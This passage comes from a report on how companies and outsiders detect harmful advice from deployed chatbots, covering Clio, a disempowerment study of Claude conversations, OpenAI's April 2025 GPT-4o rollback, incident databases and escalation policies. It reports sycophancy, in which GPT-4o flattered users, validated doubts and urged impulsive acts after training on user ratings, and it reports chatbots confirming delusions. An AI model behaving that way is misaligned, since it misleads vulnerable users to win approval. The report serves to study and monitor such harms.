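Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94 percent in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a major obstacle to running it often. In real use, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts generating spam. The pattern was visible only across many accounts, so a classifier checking one conversation at a time could not have found it. Anthropic also uses Clio to find topics on which its classifiers flag too much or too little.

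Clio's privacy protections limit its use for monitoring advice. It could show an analyst that thousands of people had asked how to replace chloride, but if only ten had asked, it would discard the group. Some of the most dangerous answers may be to rare questions like these. Even for a large group, Clio shows what people asked about, so an analyst would still have to find out whether the answers were wrong. The published analysis also left out Anthropic's business customers, so it would not have covered a bank's or clinic's assistant built on Claude.

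The privacy protections aren't perfect either. Tamkin and colleagues say formal mathematical guarantees of privacy are hard to apply to written summaries, so they rely on layers of protection and on testing. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from the summaries Clio produces.

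### Signs of harm in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used the Clio approach to look for a harm they call *disempowerment* in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A conversation is disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They counted the potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over decisions in many areas of life.

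A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of disempowerment. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That test is fairly lenient, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. The small model also removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

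The most common of the three severe kinds was potential for false beliefs, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, for instance one in an acute crisis. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent for health and wellness, and under 1 percent for software development. Software made up about 40 percent of all use, so an average across all conversations substantially understates the risk in personal advice.

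They also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and in some cases acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 percent, users had done something that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then come back to say they regretted it.

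These are probably underestimates, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and could see an outcome only if the user mentioned it in the same one. If someone asked for advice on Monday and described the result in a new chat on Friday, they could not connect the two. People who still believe something false also have no reason to report a problem, and most users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

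The trend over time is much less certain than the December rates. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common in this sample, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase.

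The increase continued gradually over several months, so the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the same time would not explain it alone. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations will become a larger share of the sample even if they are no more common overall.

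Nobody can check Anthropic's trend against OpenAI's figures either. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the two companies measure overlapping but different things, and they call for standard categories. The categories are easy to confuse, and their own paper describes OpenAI's 0.07 percent as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately.

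Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that used those ratings to judge its advice could mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had made that mistake several months earlier. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o much more *sycophantic*, meaning eager to please the user. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

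Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff try the model, and carried out an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with other users'. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the automated and A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions.

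The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User ratings probably misled OpenAI twice. In training, the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal of a good answer. It believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then measured success partly by the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to score well.

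OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. By October 2025 it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. It acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. In its account, OpenAI did not estimate how many people acted on the sycophantic advice or report what happened to them.

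A company can catch a change like this during a gradual release if it measures the right thing, since sycophancy affected enough conversations for ordinary users to notice within days. Detecting a rare harm takes a far larger test. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful advice from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Even with perfect labels, a company would need about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. If it relied on flags from the classifier in the earlier example, it would need about 20 million conversations with each version, because false alarms would hide most of the difference. The largest companies have that much traffic, but they would have to expose many people to the worse model to detect the change.

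### Problems that people notice first

The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed off noticed something that the automated measures missed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that this is common in Microsoft's services too. People reported 38.3 percent of incidents in its generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in its other cloud services. Monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms, at 11.0 percent of their reports compared with 3.8 percent for the other services.

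These people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. The incidents occurred between June 2020 and February 2024 and were mostly technical. Among the serious ones that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, about half involved slow or unavailable services and 36 percent involved failed deployments. Only 14.5 percent involved bad output, which included content filters letting harmful text through or blocking harmless requests. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap in monitoring may have narrowed since.

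The study therefore can't show what share of harmful advice goes unnoticed, but it does help explain why automated monitors struggle to detect it. They check for signs such as error messages and slow responses, and a wrong answer reaches the user quickly and without an error message. Chen and colleagues found that users were often the ones who reported bad output. That works when users can recognise bad output, as they can with gibberish, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a symptom is serious usually doesn't know the answer.

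### What the user did next

The most direct way for a company to learn what happened after its chatbot gave advice is to ask the user. A week later, the chatbot could ask whether they saw a doctor, or whether the landlord returned the deposit. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant warned, however, that users tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy.

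Uneven response rates can badly distort survey results. Suppose a company asks all its users whether its chatbot's advice harmed them, and 1 in 1,000 were harmed. If 20 percent of the harmed users reply but only 2 percent of the others do, about 1 percent of the replies will report harm, ten times the true rate. A survey can also understate harm, because someone who is in hospital or has stopped trusting the chatbot may never see the question.

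Rao and colleagues describe several obstacles. A company needs a reliable correct answer to check its system's answer against, and in live use that is often late, expensive or unavailable. Some effects show up only after long tracking, which adds to the cost. Companies also know little about who is asking, and the same answer about a medicine carries different risks for a doctor and a child. Participants also pointed to weak incentives, including pressure to move fast and little reason to disclose incidents. These are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements, but the practitioners came from government, industry and universities, and their opinions fit what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

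Better records could fill some of these gaps. If a company linked all of a user's conversations and kept them for years, it could notice that someone who asked in January about replacing salt was asking in April about hallucinations. But it would also hold a detailed history of that person's health, money and relationships, which staff could misuse, hackers could steal and courts could demand. Removing names would not fully prevent these harms. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that had been pseudonymised or aggregated.

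Anthropic has chosen to limit its storage of ordinary conversations, which protects users but also meant that Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend through an unrepresentative sample of rated chats. As a middle course, a company could ask a random sample of users for permission to keep their conversations and contact them later, and pay them so that unhappy users aren't the only ones who reply. People who agree might still differ from those who refuse, but the company would at least know how many it had asked.

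Even then, the answer would depend on when the question was asked. Three weeks after he replaced his table salt, the man with bromism might well have said the advice was working.

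## What can outsiders detect?

Outsiders learn about most harm they know of from AI advice after someone gets hurt and a doctor, relative or journalist traces the injury to a chatbot and publishes an account. Outsiders can also find faults before they make the news by examining large numbers of small complaints or by asking chatbots test questions.

### Public collections of incidents

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database, usually a news story or a public document. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) directs editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that played a part in it, and harm or a near miss. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They group articles about the same event as reports under one incident. They check that the entry matches its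 sources but don't investigate whether the sources are right, so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

It is often hard to know what would have happened without the advice. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes a 37-year-old Irish father who asked ChatGPT about a sore throat, was reassured that cancer was unlikely, and put off seeing a doctor. Months later he learned he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. He might have waited anyway, as many people do with a sore throat, so the entry doesn't show how much of the delay ChatGPT caused.

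The database's rules also exclude a lot of bad advice. Editors usually treat a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on as a product error or an "issue", meaning a hazard that hasn't yet caused an incident. A study that finds a pattern of bad advice without identifying particular events is also an issue. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a payment to a fraudster.

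By mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database was number 1828. The number of separate incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. Atherton (2026) counted 148 additions from May to July in *AI Incident Roundup*. The numbering then advanced by another 210 in about three and a half months, but this increase could be due to more news coverage or faster editing as well as more harm.

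There seems to be no published figure for the share of entries that concern advice. An earlier analysis in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 51 percent of the database's incidents as intentional and found that deepfake video generators were the most common type of system. Bad advice is rarely intentional, and it shares the remaining entries with self-driving car crashes and every other kind of accident, so it probably accounts for well under half of the total.

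The number of entries in an incident database isn't the number of people harmed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers the hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week who, by OpenAI's estimates, show signs of severe distress. Another entry covers a single warning to British consumers about inaccurate financial advice from several companies' chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries described one person each, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, almost all from three entries about large groups. Three more of the twelve described safety tests. Entries rose sixfold and cases at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure measures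 how much more dangerous chatbots became.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically collects news stories about AI. A model summarises each event and classifies it as an incident, if harm occurred, or a hazard, if harm could occur. The classifications are inconsistent. The OECD's *AI Chatbots in Healthcare Cause Privacy Breaches and Risky Medical Advice* labels a general warning about chatbots a hazard because the warning describes no actual harm. But the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice* (2026) labels an Oxford study an incident, partly because bad advice "can directly harm" health. The study appears to be Bean and colleagues' trial, in which healthy volunteers acted out scripted illnesses and nobody was injured.

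Human reviewers struggle with these judgements too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the models in the pilot matched the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, though the experts' own agreement was low.

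Smaller collections gather stories that the news may have missed. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, describes the Human Line Project, which publishes accounts of chatbot harm from visitors' submissions and media coverage. Reiter considers it more carefully edited than the much larger AI Incident Database, but doesn't know whether its stories are representative. Most people have heard of neither, so they wouldn't think to report incidents to either. The AIAAIC Repository also collects AI incidents, along with wider controversies about AI.

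All these collections favour dramatic events. One entry listed on the AI Incident Database's *Chatbots* page concerns a teenage hiker in British Columbia who needed a helicopter rescue after reportedly following Claude's directions. Unlike a rescue, a thousand people each putting a little too much of their pension into one fund would not make the news.

### Danish psychiatric notes

Medical records can contain cases that never reach a journalist. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients who used psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They scanned more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

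The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, then discussed any disagreements. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have contributed to their symptoms, including 11 with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 5 with eating disorders. The standard was broad enough that a patient who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods could count, even if the note didn't mention the chatbot's reply. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

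The 38 cases can't be turned into a rate among patients who used chatbots, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbot use and nobody knows how many patients that was. Reiter correctly notes that the cases represent less than 0.1 percent of the service's patients, but many of those patients may never have used a chatbot. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention one gives 30 percent, which is misleadingly high because staff were more likely to write about a chatbot if it seemed relevant to the illness.

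For the same reason, 38 isn't a full count. A patient might never have mentioned a chatbot, or might have used one, such as Gemini, whose name wasn't among the search terms. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". The number of notes about possible harm rose over time, but he says growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise.

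The notes cannot establish cause either. Someone developing a delusion may talk to a chatbot about it for hours, but might have become just as ill without the chatbot. The researchers say this clearly, but AIM dropped the qualification when it processed the story. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and suicides.

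Clinics could get a better estimate by asking every new patient about chatbot use and recording the answer. They could then count the patients who used chatbots and compare them with those who didn't, although people who are already getting worse may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

### Combining individual reports

Hundreds of complaints that a chatbot was too reassuring could expose a fault that one complaint would do little to prove. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people report bad experiences with a particular AI system to an administrator, who looks for patterns and acts on them. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

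The administrator of a reporting scheme first decides who may report. For a chatbot, this could include users' relatives, who may recognise a delusion before the user does. Reports could contain the conversation, an explanation of what went wrong, and details such as the user's age. They could also describe gradual problems, such as a chatbot telling a user for two weeks that they are a "chosen one", as reported by the user's partner. The administrator also decides which patterns would require action. A company running its own scheme could restore the previous version of the model, while a hospital could change its staff guidelines. A charity or regulator might have to rely on publicity or legal action.

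An earlier paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), develops a test for whether a group of people files far more than its share of reports. The administrator needs to check for this as reports arrive, but repeating an ordinary statistical test after every report would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. One version of the method avoids this problem by working like a series of bets that the group is over-represented. If it isn't, the bets don't make money on average, however long the administrator keeps betting.

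Suppose people over 65 make up 10 percent of a health chatbot's users, and the administrator wants to know whether this group files more than 20 percent of reports, which is twice its share. A running score starts at 1. Each report from someone over 65 multiplies it by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20 percent of reports come from people over 65, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to rise.

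Suppose that 22 of the first 55 reports come from older users. The score is 1.8²² × 0.8³³, or about 262. The administrator is monitoring ten groups and accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. Older users have passed it. If a group's true share of reports is within the limit, its score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, no matter how often the administrator checks. Across ten groups, the chance of any false flag is at most 1 in 20.

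In general, if a group makes up a proportion *μ* of users and the limit is *β* times that proportion, a report from the group multiplies the score by 1 + *λ*(1 − *βμ*), and any other report multiplies it by 1 − *λβμ*. The stake, *λ*, is between 0 and 1. In this example it stays at 1 for simplicity, but Dai and colleagues adjust it after each report to detect a problem sooner.

The test shows that older users report more, but they may only be more willing to complain. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per injury as the average user, their risk of injury is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. If they could be filing twice as many reports per injury, the result is no evidence of extra risk. A newspaper article that encouraged older readers to report problems could set off the alarm by itself.

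The administrator also has to know who uses the chatbot. If older people were actually 20 percent of users, the limit would be 40 percent of reports, and 22 out of 55 would only just reach it. A company may know its users' ages, but an outsider would have to rely on surveys. The test would also miss harm that affected every group equally, however many people were hurt.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. With the limit set at twice each group's share of vaccinated people, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk. But they looked only at myocarditis, which doctors already suspected was a side effect, so the result shows how quickly reports can identify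 *who* is at risk once a harm is suspected. The vaccine system also receives mandatory reports from manufacturers and health professionals, while a scheme for chatbots might depend entirely on volunteers.

Social media served as an informal reporting scheme when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues think the company acted quickly partly because the problem affected many users, who could make funny, shareable posts about it. Reddit threads from about the same time described people developing "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation. National magazines covered them, but OpenAI responded less decisively and did not release estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis until October. A problem that affects few people, or takes weeks to develop, may need a formal scheme to get noticed.

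People could flood a formal scheme with false reports, and a company that runs its own scheme could keep the findings to itself. An outside organisation might find a problem but be unable to get it fixed. Mozilla used volunteers' browser data to show that YouTube's recommendations disproportionately led people to videos they regretted watching, but YouTube never disclosed whether it changed anything in response. Outside schemes also often depend on grants, and many close when the money runs out.

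### Repeating the same questions

Outsiders can also look for bad advice without waiting for an injury. They can write a fixed set of questions, have experts agree on acceptable answers, and put the same questions to a chatbot every month or after every update. A one-off test, like the one the bromism patient's doctors ran, can't show whether the advice is getting better or worse. Each question needs several attempts in new conversations, because the answer may vary. Ideally, graders don't know which version of the chatbot produced the answers.

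Asking the same questions before and after an update makes a change easier to detect. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 500 questions wrong before an update and 40 wrong afterwards. It now gets 30 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 10 right that it used to get wrong. If the update made no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand tests. Testers who ask the questions every week would also know roughly when the change happened, even if the company didn't announce it.

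The testers can detect a doubling of the error rate with only 500 questions because they chose difficult ones, on which errors are common. The 8 percent error rate after the update is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. The studies summarised in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* (2026) found problems in about half of chatbots' answers to health questions, while the best models in Cortico's test missed about 2 percent of serious cases. Both figures could be accurate, because the first includes answers that were merely incomplete.

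Like tests before release, fixed questions can miss problems that develop over long conversations, and they don't reflect how people word their own questions. If testers publish the questions, companies can train their models to answer them, so testers need to keep some secret. Asking fixed questions is still the fastest way for an outsider to find that a system has become worse, and it works for subjects such as voting, where there may be no injury to report.

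### Disclosing flaws to the company

A researcher who finds dangerous advice needs a way to get it corrected. *Flaw disclosure* means giving the company enough evidence to reproduce a fault and fix it, as security researchers do with software. For bad advice, that evidence would include the full conversation, the system version, the date, and how often the system repeated the answer. Researchers can disclose a flaw even if it has injured no one, so disclosure can cover the dangerous answers that incident collections leave out.

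Longpre and colleagues proposed a system of this kind for general-purpose AI in 2025. Dai and colleagues say their paper reviews the law and existing ways to disclose flaws, and includes a sample process for reporting them. Researchers may be reluctant to report a flaw because a company's terms can forbid the probing that exposed it, such as posing as a suicidal teenager. Longpre and colleagues therefore want companies to offer a *safe harbour*, a commitment not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

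Such a commitment would protect researchers but wouldn't make a company fix what they found. Dai and colleagues also point out that disclosure programmes tend to deal with reports one at a time. A company could correct its chatbot's answer about replacing chloride without checking whether the chatbot gives equally bad advice about other dietary substitutions.

### What each source can detect

| Source | Severity | Frequency | Cause | Affected groups | Speed |
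|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident collections | Detailed for some cases, though reviewers disagree on ratings | Unknown; one entry may cover one person or thousands | Usually alleged | Skewed towards people in English-language news | Days for major news, but at least seven months for the bromide case |
| Danish psychiatric notes | Described by clinical staff | A partial count, with no rate among chatbot users | Chatbot's role uncertain | Psychiatric patients in one region | Slow; the search covered nearly three years |
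| Aggregated individual reporting | Depends on what people report | Relative risk between groups, if reporting habits are similar enough | Needs further investigation | Its main strength, if the mix of users is known | 61 reports for the first group in the vaccine example |
| Repeated outside testing | Potential harm only | Error rate on the test questions only | Can link a change to an update | Only those the questions represent | Days after an update, if testing is frequent |
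| Flaw disclosure | Potential harm only | Unknown | Strong evidence that the system produces the answer | Usually unknown | Can precede any injury; the fix depends on the company |

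## When should a user's case be passed to a person or an authority?

A company can take weeks to correct a fault in its chatbot, but a user who is planning suicide may need help within the hour. Case escalation can happen in steps. The chatbot can urge the user to see a professional, show the number of a crisis line, or hand the conversation to a human. The company can also alert a friend or parent, or inform the police or emergency services. The later steps bring in people who can do more to prevent harm, but they intrude more on the user's privacy.

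### How ChatGPT escalates a case

The mildest steps happen inside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ChatGPT may encourage people in distress to contact a professional, a helpline or someone they trust. ChatGPT also shows local crisis services to people who ask for instructions on self-harm. These replies are immediate, but they depend on the model recognising the danger, which ChatGPT Health did not always do in testing.

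Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a *trusted contact*. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user chooses one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the conversation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message includes nothing the user wrote.

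Parents who link their account to a teenager's may get an alert if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but they can't read the teenager's conversations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a separate process for violence against other people. Software flags an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context and decide whether to ban the user. They pass the most worrying cases on for deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

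| Step | Trigger | Reviewer | Speed | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge professional help | A sensitive conversation | None | Immediate | Yes, in the reply |
| Show a crisis line | Signs of suicidal thoughts, or a request for self-harm instructions | None | Immediate | Yes, in the reply |
| Alert a trusted contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | Small trained team | Target of under an hour | Yes, before the review |
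| Alert a parent | Possible signs of acute distress in a teenager | Trained reviewers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Inform the police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation | Not specified | Not specified |

The table has no row for handing the conversation to a human because OpenAI describes its reviewers only as reading conversations, not joining them. In the AMIE study, supervising physicians could step in, but such supervision would be hard to provide for hundreds of millions of users.

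The alerts also cover few of the ways advice can go wrong. ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact about suicide risk, but not when a user seems to be having a stroke or is about to send their savings to a fraudster. At most, it would have suggested that the man who replaced his table salt with bromide see a doctor. Trusted contacts are also unavailable on business and university accounts, so a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account cannot use the feature.

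### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Most of the victims were at the local secondary school. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI's systems had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) describes how about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

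O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the account to police in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. Reviewers had considered a referral but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's threshold then required. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon and a time in the same conversation. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria.

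OpenAI had begun revising those criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so some of the changes may have come before the attack. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts the company had banned under the old rule. Without such a review, a looser threshold protects people only from users the company flags after the change.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then gave that account to the police. It promised to improve the detection system, set up a direct contact point for Canadian police, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to flag violence.

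Some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit it filed in California in September, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court has tested this allegation.

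The province also argues that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had a warning that the police did not have, but the effect of a call would have depended on what the police did with the information in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. They might have visited the home or looked for guns, or they might have found no grounds to act.

The same month, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The federal government was already pursuing a broader online safety law, Bill C-34.

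### What companies must do by law

Canada's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would cover chatbots as well as social media. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously injure someone else. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them interact with a human. This requires more than displaying a phone number, which might lead to a recorded message outside opening hours.

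Canada's Bill C-34 would not require companies to call the police. They would have to report their criteria for doing so, "if any", how often they notified the police, and the circumstances. The public version of the report would leave out the circumstances. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Social media companies could not tell a user that they had reported a post to the police. The chatbot rules contain no such ban, so a chatbot company could apparently decide whether to tell the user.

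British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill in June but felt it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). By 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

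Two American states already have laws in force on *companion chatbots*, which can simulate a human relationship. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

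California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026 (Davis Polk, *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*). It bars companies from offering companion chatbots without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The protocol must include referral to a crisis service for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and companies must publish details of it online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

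SB 243 covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, arguably qualifies even when someone uses it mainly for tax questions. A chatbot that a bank uses only for customer service does not qualify, although a customer deep in debt might tell it about suicidal thoughts.

From 1 July 2027, companies must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports. But the law limits each report to the information it lists, which does not include the number of users, so readers will not be able to calculate a referral rate from the data.

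None of the duties in SB 243 involves a human reviewer, a relative or the police. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed additional California laws aimed at children, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### Therapists and brokers

Therapists had to decide when to break a confidence long before AI systems advised people. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a woman easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student. They questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

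In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The state's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and some allow a warning without requiring one.

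If the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account named no target, California's narrower rule might not have required a therapist to warn anyone either. But a therapist could still have asked about guns, arranged another appointment or sought to have the patient admitted to hospital. OpenAI's reviewers had no clinical relationship with the author and had only the text, which might have been a plan, a fantasy or a draft of a novel. A referral also does not guarantee protection, since the campus police released the man who later killed Tarasoff.

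Stockbrokers can pause a customer's transactions, which therapists and chatbot companies cannot do, because they hold the customer's money. Under the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, a firm must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from each individual customer. The firm may pause a payment or trade for up to 15 business days if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment prevents them from protecting their own interests. It must immediately start an internal review and, within two business days, notify the trusted contact and everyone authorised to trade on the account, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The firm can extend the pause if its review supports the suspicion.

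A pause is a useful step between doing nothing and calling the police, because the firm can release the money if it was wrong. Brokers also routinely ask customers for a contact, so their system reaches people who would never look for such a feature. ChatGPT users have to add a contact themselves in the settings. OpenAI could ask every new user for one and still let them decline.

When someone gets financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot, though, the chatbot company may see the warning signs while the bank or broker holds the money. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to move their pension into an account that a caller described as safe. ChatGPT can warn the user, but only the firm holding the pension can stop the payment, and that firm doesn't know about the conversation.

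### Missed emergencies and false alarms

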